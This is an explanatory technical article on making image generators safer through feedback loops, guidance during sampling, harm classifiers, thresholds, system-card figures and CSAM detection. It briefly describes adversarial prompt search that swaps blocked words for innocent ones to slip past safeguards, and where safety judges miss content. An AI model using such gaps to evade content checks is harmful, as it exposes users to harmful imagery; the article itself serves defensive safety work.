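# Using an image generator's own outputs to steer it away from harmful content

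## How the feedback loop works and where it can act

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written prompt. Generators learn from very large collections of captioned images, many of them scraped from the web, and from these they also learn to produce gore, hateful caricatures, and nudity that users didn't request. One way to correct a generator is to use its own pictures. Developers sample images from it, have them judged, and use the judgements to change what it produces afterwards. This cycle is a feedback loop, and one pass through it is a round. The judge can be a classifier (a model that sorts images into categories), a vision-language model that answers questions about a picture, a human reviewer, or some mixture of these.

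*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "A painting of a gorgeous woman," which contains nothing sexual but may produce a nude. If a classifier flags the image, the generator is still just as likely to produce a nude for the next person who types those words. A prompt filter won't help much, because the request is reasonable.

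Harmless-looking prompts produce inappropriate images often enough to matter. For *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but when the team generated ten images per prompt, a pair of classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate. That figure overstates the everyday rate, because the team found the prompts by searching a public gallery for pictures that matched harmful keywords. The classifiers also wrongly flag roughly 9% of harmless images, according to the paper. Still, a prompt's toxicity correlated only weakly (0.22) with how inappropriate its images were, so checking the prompt is a poor substitute for checking the image. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes the same problem in a commercial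 model, early versions of which could produce racy images from benign prompts.

### The four places to act

Once the judge has flagged a picture, the developer can change one or more of these:

- What the user sees. The provider withholds the picture, and the generator stays as it was.
- How the generator draws the next sample. The weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model) stay the same, but an extra term steers the sampling away from the flagged content.
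- What the next model learns from. The developer removes, relabels or adds training images in the light of the judgements.
- The present model's weights, through further training or a direct edit.

Blocking a picture or steering a second attempt affects one user once, while changing the training data or the weights affects every later image, including images for prompts that never caused trouble. If the judge wrongly blocks a harmless picture, one user loses it, but training on the same wrong verdict slightly affects every image the model generates afterward.

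OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, shows how much a provider can rely on blocking alone. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce violations. For one of the two models on the card, 10.4% of the sexual prompts ended in a safe image, the safety system blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe image got past it in 0.52% of cases. For hate, 87.7% ended in a safe image and the system blocked 11.9%. The blocked share seems to include requests that OpenAI refused before generating an image, so these figures don't show how often the generator itself would have drawn something explicit. But protection against sexual content plainly depends on blocking, and very little on the generator's own tendency to draw something harmless.

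A safeguard outside the model's weights also offers no protection when someone runs the model without it. Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that withholds flagged images, but Schramowski and colleagues found a public website where the model produced such images, apparently without restriction. A change to the weights is present in every copy of the changed model, though further training may undo it.

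The training data is the natural target when the fault started there. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of a country followed by "body", generating 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data had the same skew. Of its 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Blocking explicit outputs would hide this pattern from users but leave its cause in place. However, *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* argues that data filtering works only for overtly harmful material, and that retraining to fix a problem found afterward is extremely expensive.

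The four places also interact. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data, because they argue that the sampler can't steer away from nudity if the model has never learned what it looks like. Their test gives this argument only limited support. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training images, steering and filtering together did better than either alone. But the developers had not filtered the separately trained text encoder, so the model may have kept enough of the concept for steering to work.

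### How a diffusion model draws an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps, often around 50. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler subtracts a small part of that estimate. The network learns to estimate noise by training on real images with known amounts of noise added. Because each step changes the whole picture slightly, a developer can steer the result by adding another adjustment at every step. This is called guidance, and it has two main forms.

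Classifier guidance uses a separate model. Dhariwal and Nichol, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), introduced it to improve image quality, with no thought of safety. Write $x_t$ for the noisy image at step $t$. The score, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, is the direction in which a small change would make $x_t$ more probable under the model. A sampler that wants images with some label $y$ needs the score of $p(x_t \mid y)$ instead, and Bayes' rule splits that into two parts:

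$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t)$$

*Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) derives the method in much this way, as the diffusion model's log-probability plus the classifier's. The diffusion model supplies the first part and a classifier the second. With an adjustable strength, which *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) writes as $\eta$, the guided score is

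$$\tilde{s}(x_t, y) = s_\theta(x_t) + \eta\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$$

Here $s_\theta(x_t)$ is the score estimated by the diffusion model with weights $\theta$, and $p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the classifier with weights $\phi$ gives to label $y$ for the noisy image $x_t$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}$ is how fast the quantity after it changes as each number in $x_t$ increases. Setting $\eta = 0$ turns guidance off, and larger values strengthen it.

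For safety, $y$ would be "harmless". If the classifier puts the probability of harm at $h$, the gradient towards "harmless" works out as

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log(1-h) = -\frac{h}{1-h}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log h$$

The factor $h/(1-h)$ is about 0.01 when $h$ is 1%, and 9 when $h$ is 90%, so the push is weak on images that already look harmless and grows as they look more harmful. Subtracting the gradient of $\log h$ omits this factor and can keep altering harmless images.

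Classifier guidance has some drawbacks. The classifier has to work on noisy images, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, so a developer can't use one that has only seen finished pictures. The textbook also notes that guidance makes images look better but noticeably less varied. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) points out that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image until a classifier gets it wrong. With a safety classifier, the sampler may therefore arrive at a harmful image that the classifier scores as harmless.

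Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed in the same paper, does away with the classifier. During training the developer randomly drops the prompt from some examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At sampling time the sampler computes both predictions and extrapolates from one through the other:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(x_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + g\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr)$$

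In this formula, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the noise the network predicts without a prompt (the unconditional prediction), $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)$ is the noise it predicts given the encoded prompt $c$ (the conditional prediction), and $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the value the sampler uses. The guidance scale $g$ sets how far the sampler moves from the unconditional prediction toward the conditional one. At $g = 0$ the sampler ignores the prompt, at $g = 1$ it uses the conditional prediction, and above 1 it moves past it, which makes the image match the prompt more closely. Schramowski and colleagues give 0 to 20 as the usual range.

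The two formulas are closely related because noise prediction and score differ only by a factor, $s_\theta(x_t) = -\epsilon_\theta(x_t)/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise at step $t$. By Bayes' rule again, the bracketed difference is then proportional to the gradient of an implied classifier that measures how well the noisy image fits the prompt. To steer away from something, the developer describes it in words, computes a third prediction conditioned on that description, and subtracts the resulting guidance toward it. Safe latent diffusion, from Schramowski and colleagues, is a version of this that needs no extra training.

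Guidance forms a feedback loop only when a judgement on an actual output triggers it or adjusts its strength, as in the guided second attempt that OpenAI used for DALL·E 3. A sampler that always steers away from the word "nudity" has no such loop, because its steering doesn't depend on any judgement of its pictures.

### How an autoregressive model differs

An autoregressive image model builds a picture from a fixed stock of parts, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. The stock is a codebook: a numbered list of vectors, each standing for a small visual pattern. Given a prompt, the model predicts which entry should come first, feeds that entry's vector back in as input, predicts the next, and continues until it has a full sequence of $K$ entries (called tokens). A decoder then converts the sequence into pixels. If $x$ is the prompt and $k_i$ the $i$-th token, the probability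 of the whole sequence is

$$p(k_1,\dots,k_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p(k_i \mid k_1,\dots,k_{i-1},\,x)$$

Autoregressive generators that build images from discrete codebook tokens are in some ways harder to steer than diffusion models. A gradient describes small changes, which the sampler cannot apply directly because it has to choose whole codebook entries. It also cannot revise a token after choosing it, whereas a diffusion sampler can still change any part of the image late in sampling. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* argues for similar reasons that safety methods built for the continuous space of diffusion models do not transfer well, and edits the codebook instead. Classifier-free guidance transfers better, because a developer can extrapolate from the token scores a model computes with and without the prompt.

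This design also suits feedback loops because many recent autoregressive generators are unified models, in which one network both generates images and answers questions about them. The generator can therefore evaluate its own outputs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's move to a unified model in March 2025, from the separate DALL·E 3 series to image generation built into GPT-4o. For moderation, however, OpenAI's Images 2.5 system uses a separate safety model to check both inputs and outputs.

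### What counts as harmful

Providers' lists of harmful content overlap a good deal. Schramowski and colleagues used seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The categories on OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 include sexual content, hate, violence and gore, self-harm, extremism, political content and abuse, plus a residual group that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. OpenAI singles out these depictions because the model's greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing. They are also hard for an image classifier to catch, because a nudity detector may give a picture that harms a real person the same score as a picture of an invented one.

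How strictly to define a category of harm is a policy choice. Schramowski and colleagues observe that an adult artist may find a nude in oils acceptable, while the same picture is a problem if a child is using the generator. Their own tests for sexual content counted only exposed genitalia, not other provocative images. A stricter rule would have raised the measured rate of harm without any change in the generator. Likewise, if the policy changes between two rounds of a feedback loop, part of the apparent progress or decline comes from that change.

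A stricter judge also withholds more harmless images, and the volume of images makes that number large. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI in November 2026, its users create about 4 billion images a week. If nearly all of those are harmless, a judge with a false positive rate of just 1% would withhold about 40 million acceptable images every week. Human reviewers could check only a small fraction of that volume, so most images have to be judged automatically.

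### One correction and many rounds of training

Blocking or redrawing pictures doesn't change the generator, so the hundredth correction is no riskier than the first. A single round of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) does change it, but the risk is still limited because the original model learned mostly from photographs and artwork made by people, and the developer can compare the new model with the original and discard it if necessary.

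Errors can compound when a generator is repeatedly trained on its own images, because each round's generator supplies the training images for the next. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects classical nudes in the first round. The retrained generator draws fewer of them, so fewer reach the judge in the second round, and the mistake becomes both more entrenched and harder to notice. The best-known failures of training on a model's own outputs, including model collapse (a loss of quality or variety over successive rounds), arise in this repeated setting, so they give little reason to distrust a one-off block or a guided redraw.

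The codebook method repeats the feedback loop, though it changes only a small part of the model. In each round, the generator labels its own pictures, and the developer uses those labels to edit the codebook, then uses safe pictures as training data to restore the lost quality. The paper lists the risk that the generator will mislabel pictures, and that those errors will propagate, as an inherent limitation of models that improve themselves.

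## Labelling outputs and building the classifier

To build a classifier for a generator's outputs, developers write down what counts as harmful, choose prompts, generate images from them, label the images, train the classifier on the labelled images, and pick the score above which it flags an image. Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to notice. If the labels are consistently wrong in some way, the classifier learns the mistake, and a test set that the same people labelled by the same rules won't reveal it.

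### Writing the specification and choosing prompts

The specification is the written rule that labellers follow. It has to settle borderline cases, because a heading like "sexual content" is too vague to do so. OpenAI found, for example, that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew nudity in a medical context. These pictures broke the company's policy, but a labeller given only the heading might well have approved them. The specification should also tell labellers whether to judge the picture alone or together with its prompt, and what to do with a picture that nobody can make out.

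Automated judges need these definitions too. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared eight image-safety classifiers, using eleven categories of harm from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. One of the eight was GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. The team measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate (the share of harmful images that a judge flags, also called recall) with precision (the share of flagged images that really are harmful):

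$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4V scored 0.61 when the team asked it only to classify each image as safe or unsafe. It scored 0.68 and 0.71 on the same images with the two prompts that included the definitions, one of which also told it to forget its own idea of "unsafe".

OpenAI evaluated DALL·E 3 using requests from an early trial with real users and synthetic prompts written by GPT-4. Real requests show what people ask for, but they include few examples of rare problems. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would turn up about ten times in 100,000 requests, roughly the size of the trial OpenAI analysed. Synthetic prompts can supply many more cases of a rare problem, but only if somebody has already thought of it.

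Adversarial search is a third source. People or programs look for prompts that get past the safeguards, often by replacing a blocked word with an innocent one that produces the same picture. This finds weaknesses that ordinary use might not expose for months, but it doesn't measure how common they are. OpenAI describes its own red teaming (testing by people who try to make the system misbehave) as an exploration, not a comprehensive assessment. Developers should record which source each prompt came from and report the results separately, because the harm rate on adversarial prompts can be many times the rate in ordinary use.

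Developers should sample from the same version of the generator that users get, with the same settings. They should draw several images per prompt because one prompt can give both harmless and harmful pictures. Images from the same prompt tend to look alike, so the classifier will seem better than it is if some go into the training set and others into the test set. All the images from a prompt should therefore go into the same set.

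### Labelling, and how far people agree

For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 images by searching with 158 keywords for unsafe content. About 5,800 came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, and about 7,100 from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-made pictures. Two of the researchers independently labelled each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable. Where they disagreed, a third added a label and the majority decided. They then assigned each unsafe image to a single category, based on the main type of unsafe content it showed.

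Even with written definitions, the three agreed only moderately. The team measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement that labellers reach, $P_o$, with the agreement that would arise by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The UnsafeBench labels reached a kappa of 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. So some of a classifier's apparent errors on this dataset are pictures that people would also disagree about, and a small gain in its score may only mean that it agrees more often with the three people who labelled the images. The researchers also marked 29% of the AI-made images and 13% of the web images as not applicable and excluded them from the tests. Many of these were among the hardest pictures, and a deployed classifier would still have to label images like them.

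It's worth keeping every labeller's vote. If the developer stores only the majority label, an image that split the labellers two to one looks as certain in the training data as an obvious case. Disputed images also show where the specification is vague, so someone with authority over the policy can rule on them and add the ruling to the specification.

### Choosing which images to label next

Labelling images at random wastes a lot of effort when harmful ones are rare. In active learning, developers instead use the current classifier to choose which images people label next. OpenAI described two techniques for this in a 2022 post about the training data for DALL·E 2. The company was filtering images from the internet, but both techniques would also work on generated images.

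OpenAI wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, and trained a first classifier. It then set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly every harmful image, along with a great many harmless ones, and asked people to label the flagged images. Most were harmless, and adding them to the training set with that label reduced the next classifier's false positive rate. This technique also spares labellers from looking mostly at harmful images, but it can't help with harmful images that the classifier misses even at the low threshold.

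To find more of those, OpenAI first used cross-validation, which means training on part of the labelled data, testing on the rest, and repeating with different splits. It trained hundreds of classifiers this way and noted which harmful images they tended to classify as harmless. It then searched the unlabelled pool for the images most similar to these and had people label them. It measured similarity in a perceptual feature space, where a network represents each picture as a list of numbers and pictures that look alike get similar numbers. Training on the newly found harmful images reduces the false negative rate, the share of harmful images that the classifier misses.

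Neighbour search has to start from a harmful image that somebody has already labelled. If a kind of harm has no labelled examples, the developer has to discover it through user reports, red teaming, or a random sample of unflagged images.

### The DALL·E 3 racy-image classifier

OpenAI's 2023 classifier for racy images (those with nudity or sexual content) is old, but the company published the effect of each change it made, so readers can see which ones mattered. The classifier used CLIP, an existing network that converts an image into a list of numbers describing its content. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained a small model to turn those numbers into a safety score.

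At first OpenAI labelled images by their prompts. It ran each prompt through a text-moderation tool and gave the resulting label, safe or unsafe, to the pictures generated from it. This saved labour, but unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures, so the classifier was learning from ordinary scenes labelled "racy". Some unsafe pictures were presumably labelled safe too, since early versions also drew racy images from harmless prompts.

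Checking every training image by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft service that scores how likely an image is to be racy. The service's own yes-or-no output wasn't reliable enough, and OpenAI looked for a better cut-off score. It ranked the images within each label group by Microsoft's score, took 1,024 of them evenly from the rankings, and checked these by hand. It used the results to choose a cut-off, then relabelled the whole dataset with it. The corrected labels still depend on what Microsoft's model can recognise.

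Another problem was pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To make training examples of these, OpenAI started with 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy images and used an already trained classifier to pick the ones whose labels looked most reliable. It then filled a random region covering 20% of each non-racy image with a racy one. If every altered picture had been racy, the classifier could have learned to detect the pasting, so OpenAI also made a matching set in which it filled the same region with another non-racy image.

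The table gives the results after each change. The false positive rate comes from a test set that OpenAI called eval1. The true positive rates come from two others, called alpha and hard64. The name "alpha" suggests that its images came from the early user trial. Hard64 is a set of 64 racy images, many with only a small offensive region.

| Change (each row adds to the one above) | False positive rate, eval1 | True positive rate, alpha | True positive rate, hard64 |
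|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
| Relabelling with Microsoft's scores | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Cut-and-paste images | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Three crops per image | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Relabelling helped most, cutting the false positive rate by more than seven percentage points and raising the number of hard64 images that the classifier caught from 7 to 24. With the cut-and-paste images added, it caught ten more on hard64 and no more on alpha, as one would expect of a remedy for small offensive regions. The last gain needed no training. The classifier had been scoring only a central square of each picture, so OpenAI had it score three overlapping or adjacent crops and keep the highest score. Taking the highest of three scores can't lower the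 false positive rate and would normally raise it, but the rate on eval1 didn't change, possibly because its images were already square.

OpenAI also reported AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random racy image higher than a random harmless one (50% is guessing). On a set of red-team images, even the first classifier reached 98.4%, and the later changes added almost nothing. On alpha, the first classifier reached only 63.7%, and the cut-and-paste version reached 85.1%. Testing only on the red-team images would have hidden how much the first classifier could still improve.

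### Setting the threshold

Suppose the classifier gives an image a probability $p$ of being harmful. If missing a harmful image costs $C_m$ and wrongly flagging a harmless one costs $C_f$, flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the image through is larger:

$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. How bad each error is depends on what happens to flagged images. When OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, it chose a threshold that would remove nearly all the bad images, even though many good ones would go too, because it could train the model on more images later but would find it much harder to remove what the model had already learned. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, most of which didn't violate the policy, and skewed the ratio of men to women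 in the remaining images. A developer who uses one classifier for several purposes should keep its raw scores and set a threshold for each.

The formula only works if $p$ is accurate, and a classifier that trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless images will give values of $p$ that are far too high in ordinary use. If the two kinds of image look the same in training as in use, and only their proportions differ, Bayes' rule gives the correction. With $\pi$ as the share of harmful images in use, and a training set that was half harmful,

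$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}} = \frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 0.5% of real outputs are harmful, a score of 90% from such a classifier corresponds to a real probability of only about 4%.

The rarity of harmful images also limits how far anyone can trust a flag. If $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

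Suppose a classifier with a true positive rate of 92% labels a million images, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful and 995,000 are harmless.

| | False positive rate 10% | False positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images flagged | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Harmless images flagged | 99,500 | 4,975 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 4% | about 48% |
| Harmful images that pass | 400 | 400 |

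OpenAI reported a false positive rate close to 10% for its 2023 classifier on eval1. The share of harmful images here is only an assumption, but if it holds, a developer who used a classifier with a 10% false positive rate and trained the generator to avoid the flagged images would mostly be training it to avoid harmless ones. At a rate of 0.5%, about half the flagged images would still be harmless, so someone should check them before training.

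A stricter threshold usually won't get a developer from the first column to the second, because the classifier will also miss more harmful images. To keep the true positive rate at 92%, the developer needs a better classifier or a second check on every image the classifier flags. The second check can remove false alarms, but it can't recover the 400 harmful images the classifier missed.

Those 400 are also hard to count. In either column they make up less than one in 2,000 of the unflagged images, so a reviewer who checked 10,000 unflagged images at random would expect to find about four. To estimate the miss rate reasonably well, a developer has to label many harmless images, or sample mostly from images that scored just below the threshold and correct the estimate for that uneven sampling.

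Precision also falls as the generator improves. Suppose later rounds cut the harmful share tenfold, to 0.05%, while the classifier keeps its true positive rate of 92% and its false positive rate of 0.5%. Only about 8% of its flags would then be correct, down from 48%. If the developer used those flags as training examples without checking them, errors could build up over further rounds.

### Photographs and AI-made images

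Many image classifiers were trained on images from the web, and some of them do worse on generated images. In UnsafeBench, the classifier that came with Stable Diffusion had an F1 score of 0.83 on sexual images from the web and 0.73 on AI-made ones. NSFW Detector, which was trained only on real-world images, fell from 0.78 to 0.68, and NudeNet, trained the same way, fell from 0.65 to 0.60. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-made images, scored higher on those, at 0.82 compared with 0.69 on images from the web.

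Qu and colleagues looked through the classifiers' mistakes and found two features that were common in AI-made images. Many images showed nudity or violence in the style of a painting or drawing, which classifiers often passed as safe. Others were grids of four or nine small pictures, which classifiers also often got wrong. The difficulty with grids resembles OpenAI's difficulty with small offensive regions. The natural remedy for both is to include the generator's own outputs in the training data. These outputs have to be recent, because a new version of the generator may favour other styles.

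Hateful images were harder to classify than sexual ones. The best F1 score on the hate category was 0.53, from Q16, a classifier trained to recognise morally objectionable images, followed by GPT-4V with 0.42. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. The harmless images had turned up in searches for hateful keywords, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary pictures, but the missed hateful images are still worrying. Both systems missed the same 58 hateful images, including some with tattooed swastikas and a well-known antisemitic caricature, so flagging an image whenever either system did would not have caught them.

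Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet and treat an image as unsafe if either one flags it, as Schramowski and colleagues did. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.67 for this pair on the UnsafeBench categories it covers, so published harm rates that rely on the pair contain a good deal of error. Precision would be much lower on ordinary outputs, because 40% of the images in UnsafeBench are unsafe and ordinary outputs contain a smaller share.

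These tests are from 2024, and developers now have better tools. Qu and colleagues released PerspectiveVision, an open-source classifier made by fine-tuning the vision-language model LLaVA on their labelled images. They report that it outperformed the other classifiers on five outside datasets. Google's ShieldGemma 2, from 2025, also has downloadable weights and checks images against policies on sexual content, violence and dangerous activity. Developers who don't want to run a model themselves can use OpenAI's free moderation service. According to a June 2026 note for developers, it accepts images as well as text and returns a score and a verdict for each category of harm. Any of these can serve as a starting point, but their definitions may not match the developer's specification. Developers can test how well they match on a few thousand labelled outputs from their own generator.

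### Reasoning models as judges

OpenAI's recent image products use a separate safety model, which the company calls a safety reasoning model. It takes in both text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the company's content policies. According to the card for Images 2.5, it also reasons about the intent of the prompt. This should help with images whose harm lies in their meaning, which a nudity detector isn't designed to flag. For example, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check infographics drawn by its Images 2.0 system, and in a few cases the expert found them accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks.

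OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives detection rates for this judge. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts. A separate automated grader, which judges each image ten times and takes the consensus, found that 685 of them broke the policy. The safety reasoning model flagged 598 of these (87.3%) by checking the image. A check on the prompt flagged 529, including 60 that the image check missed. Together the two checks caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

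The product also has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons before it draws and turns many harmful requests into harmless ones. In this mode only 6.7% of the images broke the policy, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. But the two checks together caught only 87.5% of them, so the share of all attempts that ended in an undetected harmful image was almost the same, at about 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode. A plausible explanation for the lower detection rate is that thinking mode prevents the obvious violations and leaves the subtle ones, which are harder to detect. If so, a judge's true positive rate may change from one round of a feedback loop to the next, even if nobody changes the judge.

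These rates warrant some caution. The grader supplies the list of harmful images, so a harmful image that both the grader and the safety reasoning model overlook doesn't count as a miss. Ten judgements from one grader reduce random errors but not consistent ones. OpenAI acknowledges on the Images 2.5 card that its automated labels may contain errors. Neither card gives the judge's false positive rate on ordinary requests, so readers can't work out how many acceptable images it withholds.

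Comparisons between cards are risky too. The Images 2.0 card reports that the standard mode let through 0.87% of attempts. The later card uses Images 2.0 as a baseline and reports 1.64% for it, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have differed. The newer system's two models let through 1.09% and 1.41% on that later test, and OpenAI says none of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant.

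Large vision-language models are also slow and expensive. In 2024 Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V to classify 1,000 images. At that rate, a million images would cost about $20,000. Prices have surely changed, but a large vision-language model will still cost more per image than a small classifier. One compromise is to run the small classifier on every image at a low threshold and send only the flagged images to the larger model. The pair will then miss any harmful image that the small classifier doesn't flag.

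### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

Companies have long looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI does this and also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on uploads to find uncatalogued images. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list, so the classifier matters more for a generator's outputs.

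In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier, free to vetted organisations, together with OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be correct. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* says the result came from early internal evaluations. It may not carry over to a generator's outputs because the test used uploads, although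 the classifier has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

Early users of the classifier reported figures that measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is the precision for the highest scores only. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is the true positive rate for one kind of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules.

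The card also breaks down performance by age, race and sex. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images with the tag "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups on the card. They caution that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that the gap matters in practice only if the test set resembles real material. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the numbers, since other developers of such classifiers don't, and nobody can tell whether theirs do any better. An overall true positive rate would have hidden this gap, so anyone building a judge for a feedback loop should measure it separately for different groups of people. Later rounds will correct less of the harmful content involving groups for which the judge misses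 more.

### Protecting reviewers and staying within the law

People still have to look at some of the images. Runway, which makes image and video generators, reports in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its staff manually review all flagged content. In 2025 it submitted 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Organisations that want OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST offers a free tool that does both.

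Labelling harmful images can harm the people who do it. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the mental-health risks of seeing large amounts of traumatic material, and say that one purpose of child-safety classifiers is to protect investigators. Qu and colleagues labelled all of their nearly 13,000 images themselves to avoid exposing anyone else. That was considerate, but it meant three researchers' opinions decided every label.

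Lowering the classifier's false positive rate reduces reviewers' total hours but not the number of harmful images they see. In the example of a million images, they see 4,600 harmful pictures at either rate. At 10%, those are spread among nearly 100,000 harmless ones, while at 0.5% almost every second picture is harmful. Since each hour then contains more harmful images, managers should limit how many a reviewer sees as well as how long a shift lasts. Scores can help by putting the most urgent cases first. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists a Google service that assigns each image a review priority.

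Possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, so a developer can't follow the usual procedure of sampling images, storing them and passing them to labellers. UnsafeBench contains no CSAM, and the team's ethics board approved the work on that understanding. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier through a partnership with NCMEC, which holds material from past cases under controlled access. Most developers have no such partner, so they have to rely on other organisations' classifiers and can't easily check how well those work on their own generator's outputs.

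Even testing whether a generator could produce CSAM is legally risky, because a successful test creates an illegal image. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to prevent CSAM, which suggests that developers can't count on one now. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a narrower solution, an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate such material. Before running any such test, a UK developer would have to confirm that the power is in force and that its own designation covers the test.

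## Correcting an image at the time of generation

When the judge flags a picture, a provider can respond without changing the generator's weights. The simplest response is to withhold the picture. The provider can also sample again from the same prompt, revise the prompt after looking at the picture, or steer the sampler away from the content the judge flagged.

### Blocking and sampling again

Blocking requires generating and judging only one image, but the user gets nothing, even when the judge was wrong. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* that some systems return a black image, which may upset people. The obvious remedy is to generate another image from the same prompt with fresh noise, and repeat until one passes.

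How well this works depends on the share of samples that are harmful ($h$), the share of those that the judge misses ($m$), and the judge's false positive rate ($f$). The share of attempts that pass is

$$a = hm + (1-h)(1-f)$$

If a fraction $h$ of samples is harmful, the judge misses a fraction $m$ of those, and it accepts a fraction $a$ of all samples, then the harmful share of delivered images is $hm/a$, and each delivered image takes $1/a$ attempts on average. Suppose 20% of samples are harmful, the judge misses 8% of those, and it wrongly rejects 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 16 harmful and 720 harmless images pass. About 2.2% of delivered images are therefore harmful, and each delivered image takes an average of 1.36 attempts.

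Blocking alone and resampling produce the same share of harmful images among those delivered. Blocking leaves 264 of every 1,000 requests without an image, and only 1.6% of requests end with a harmful one. Resampling delivers an image for every request, which raises that 1.6% to 2.2%. Users can retry blocked requests themselves, so blocking without a limit on retries may amount to resampling.

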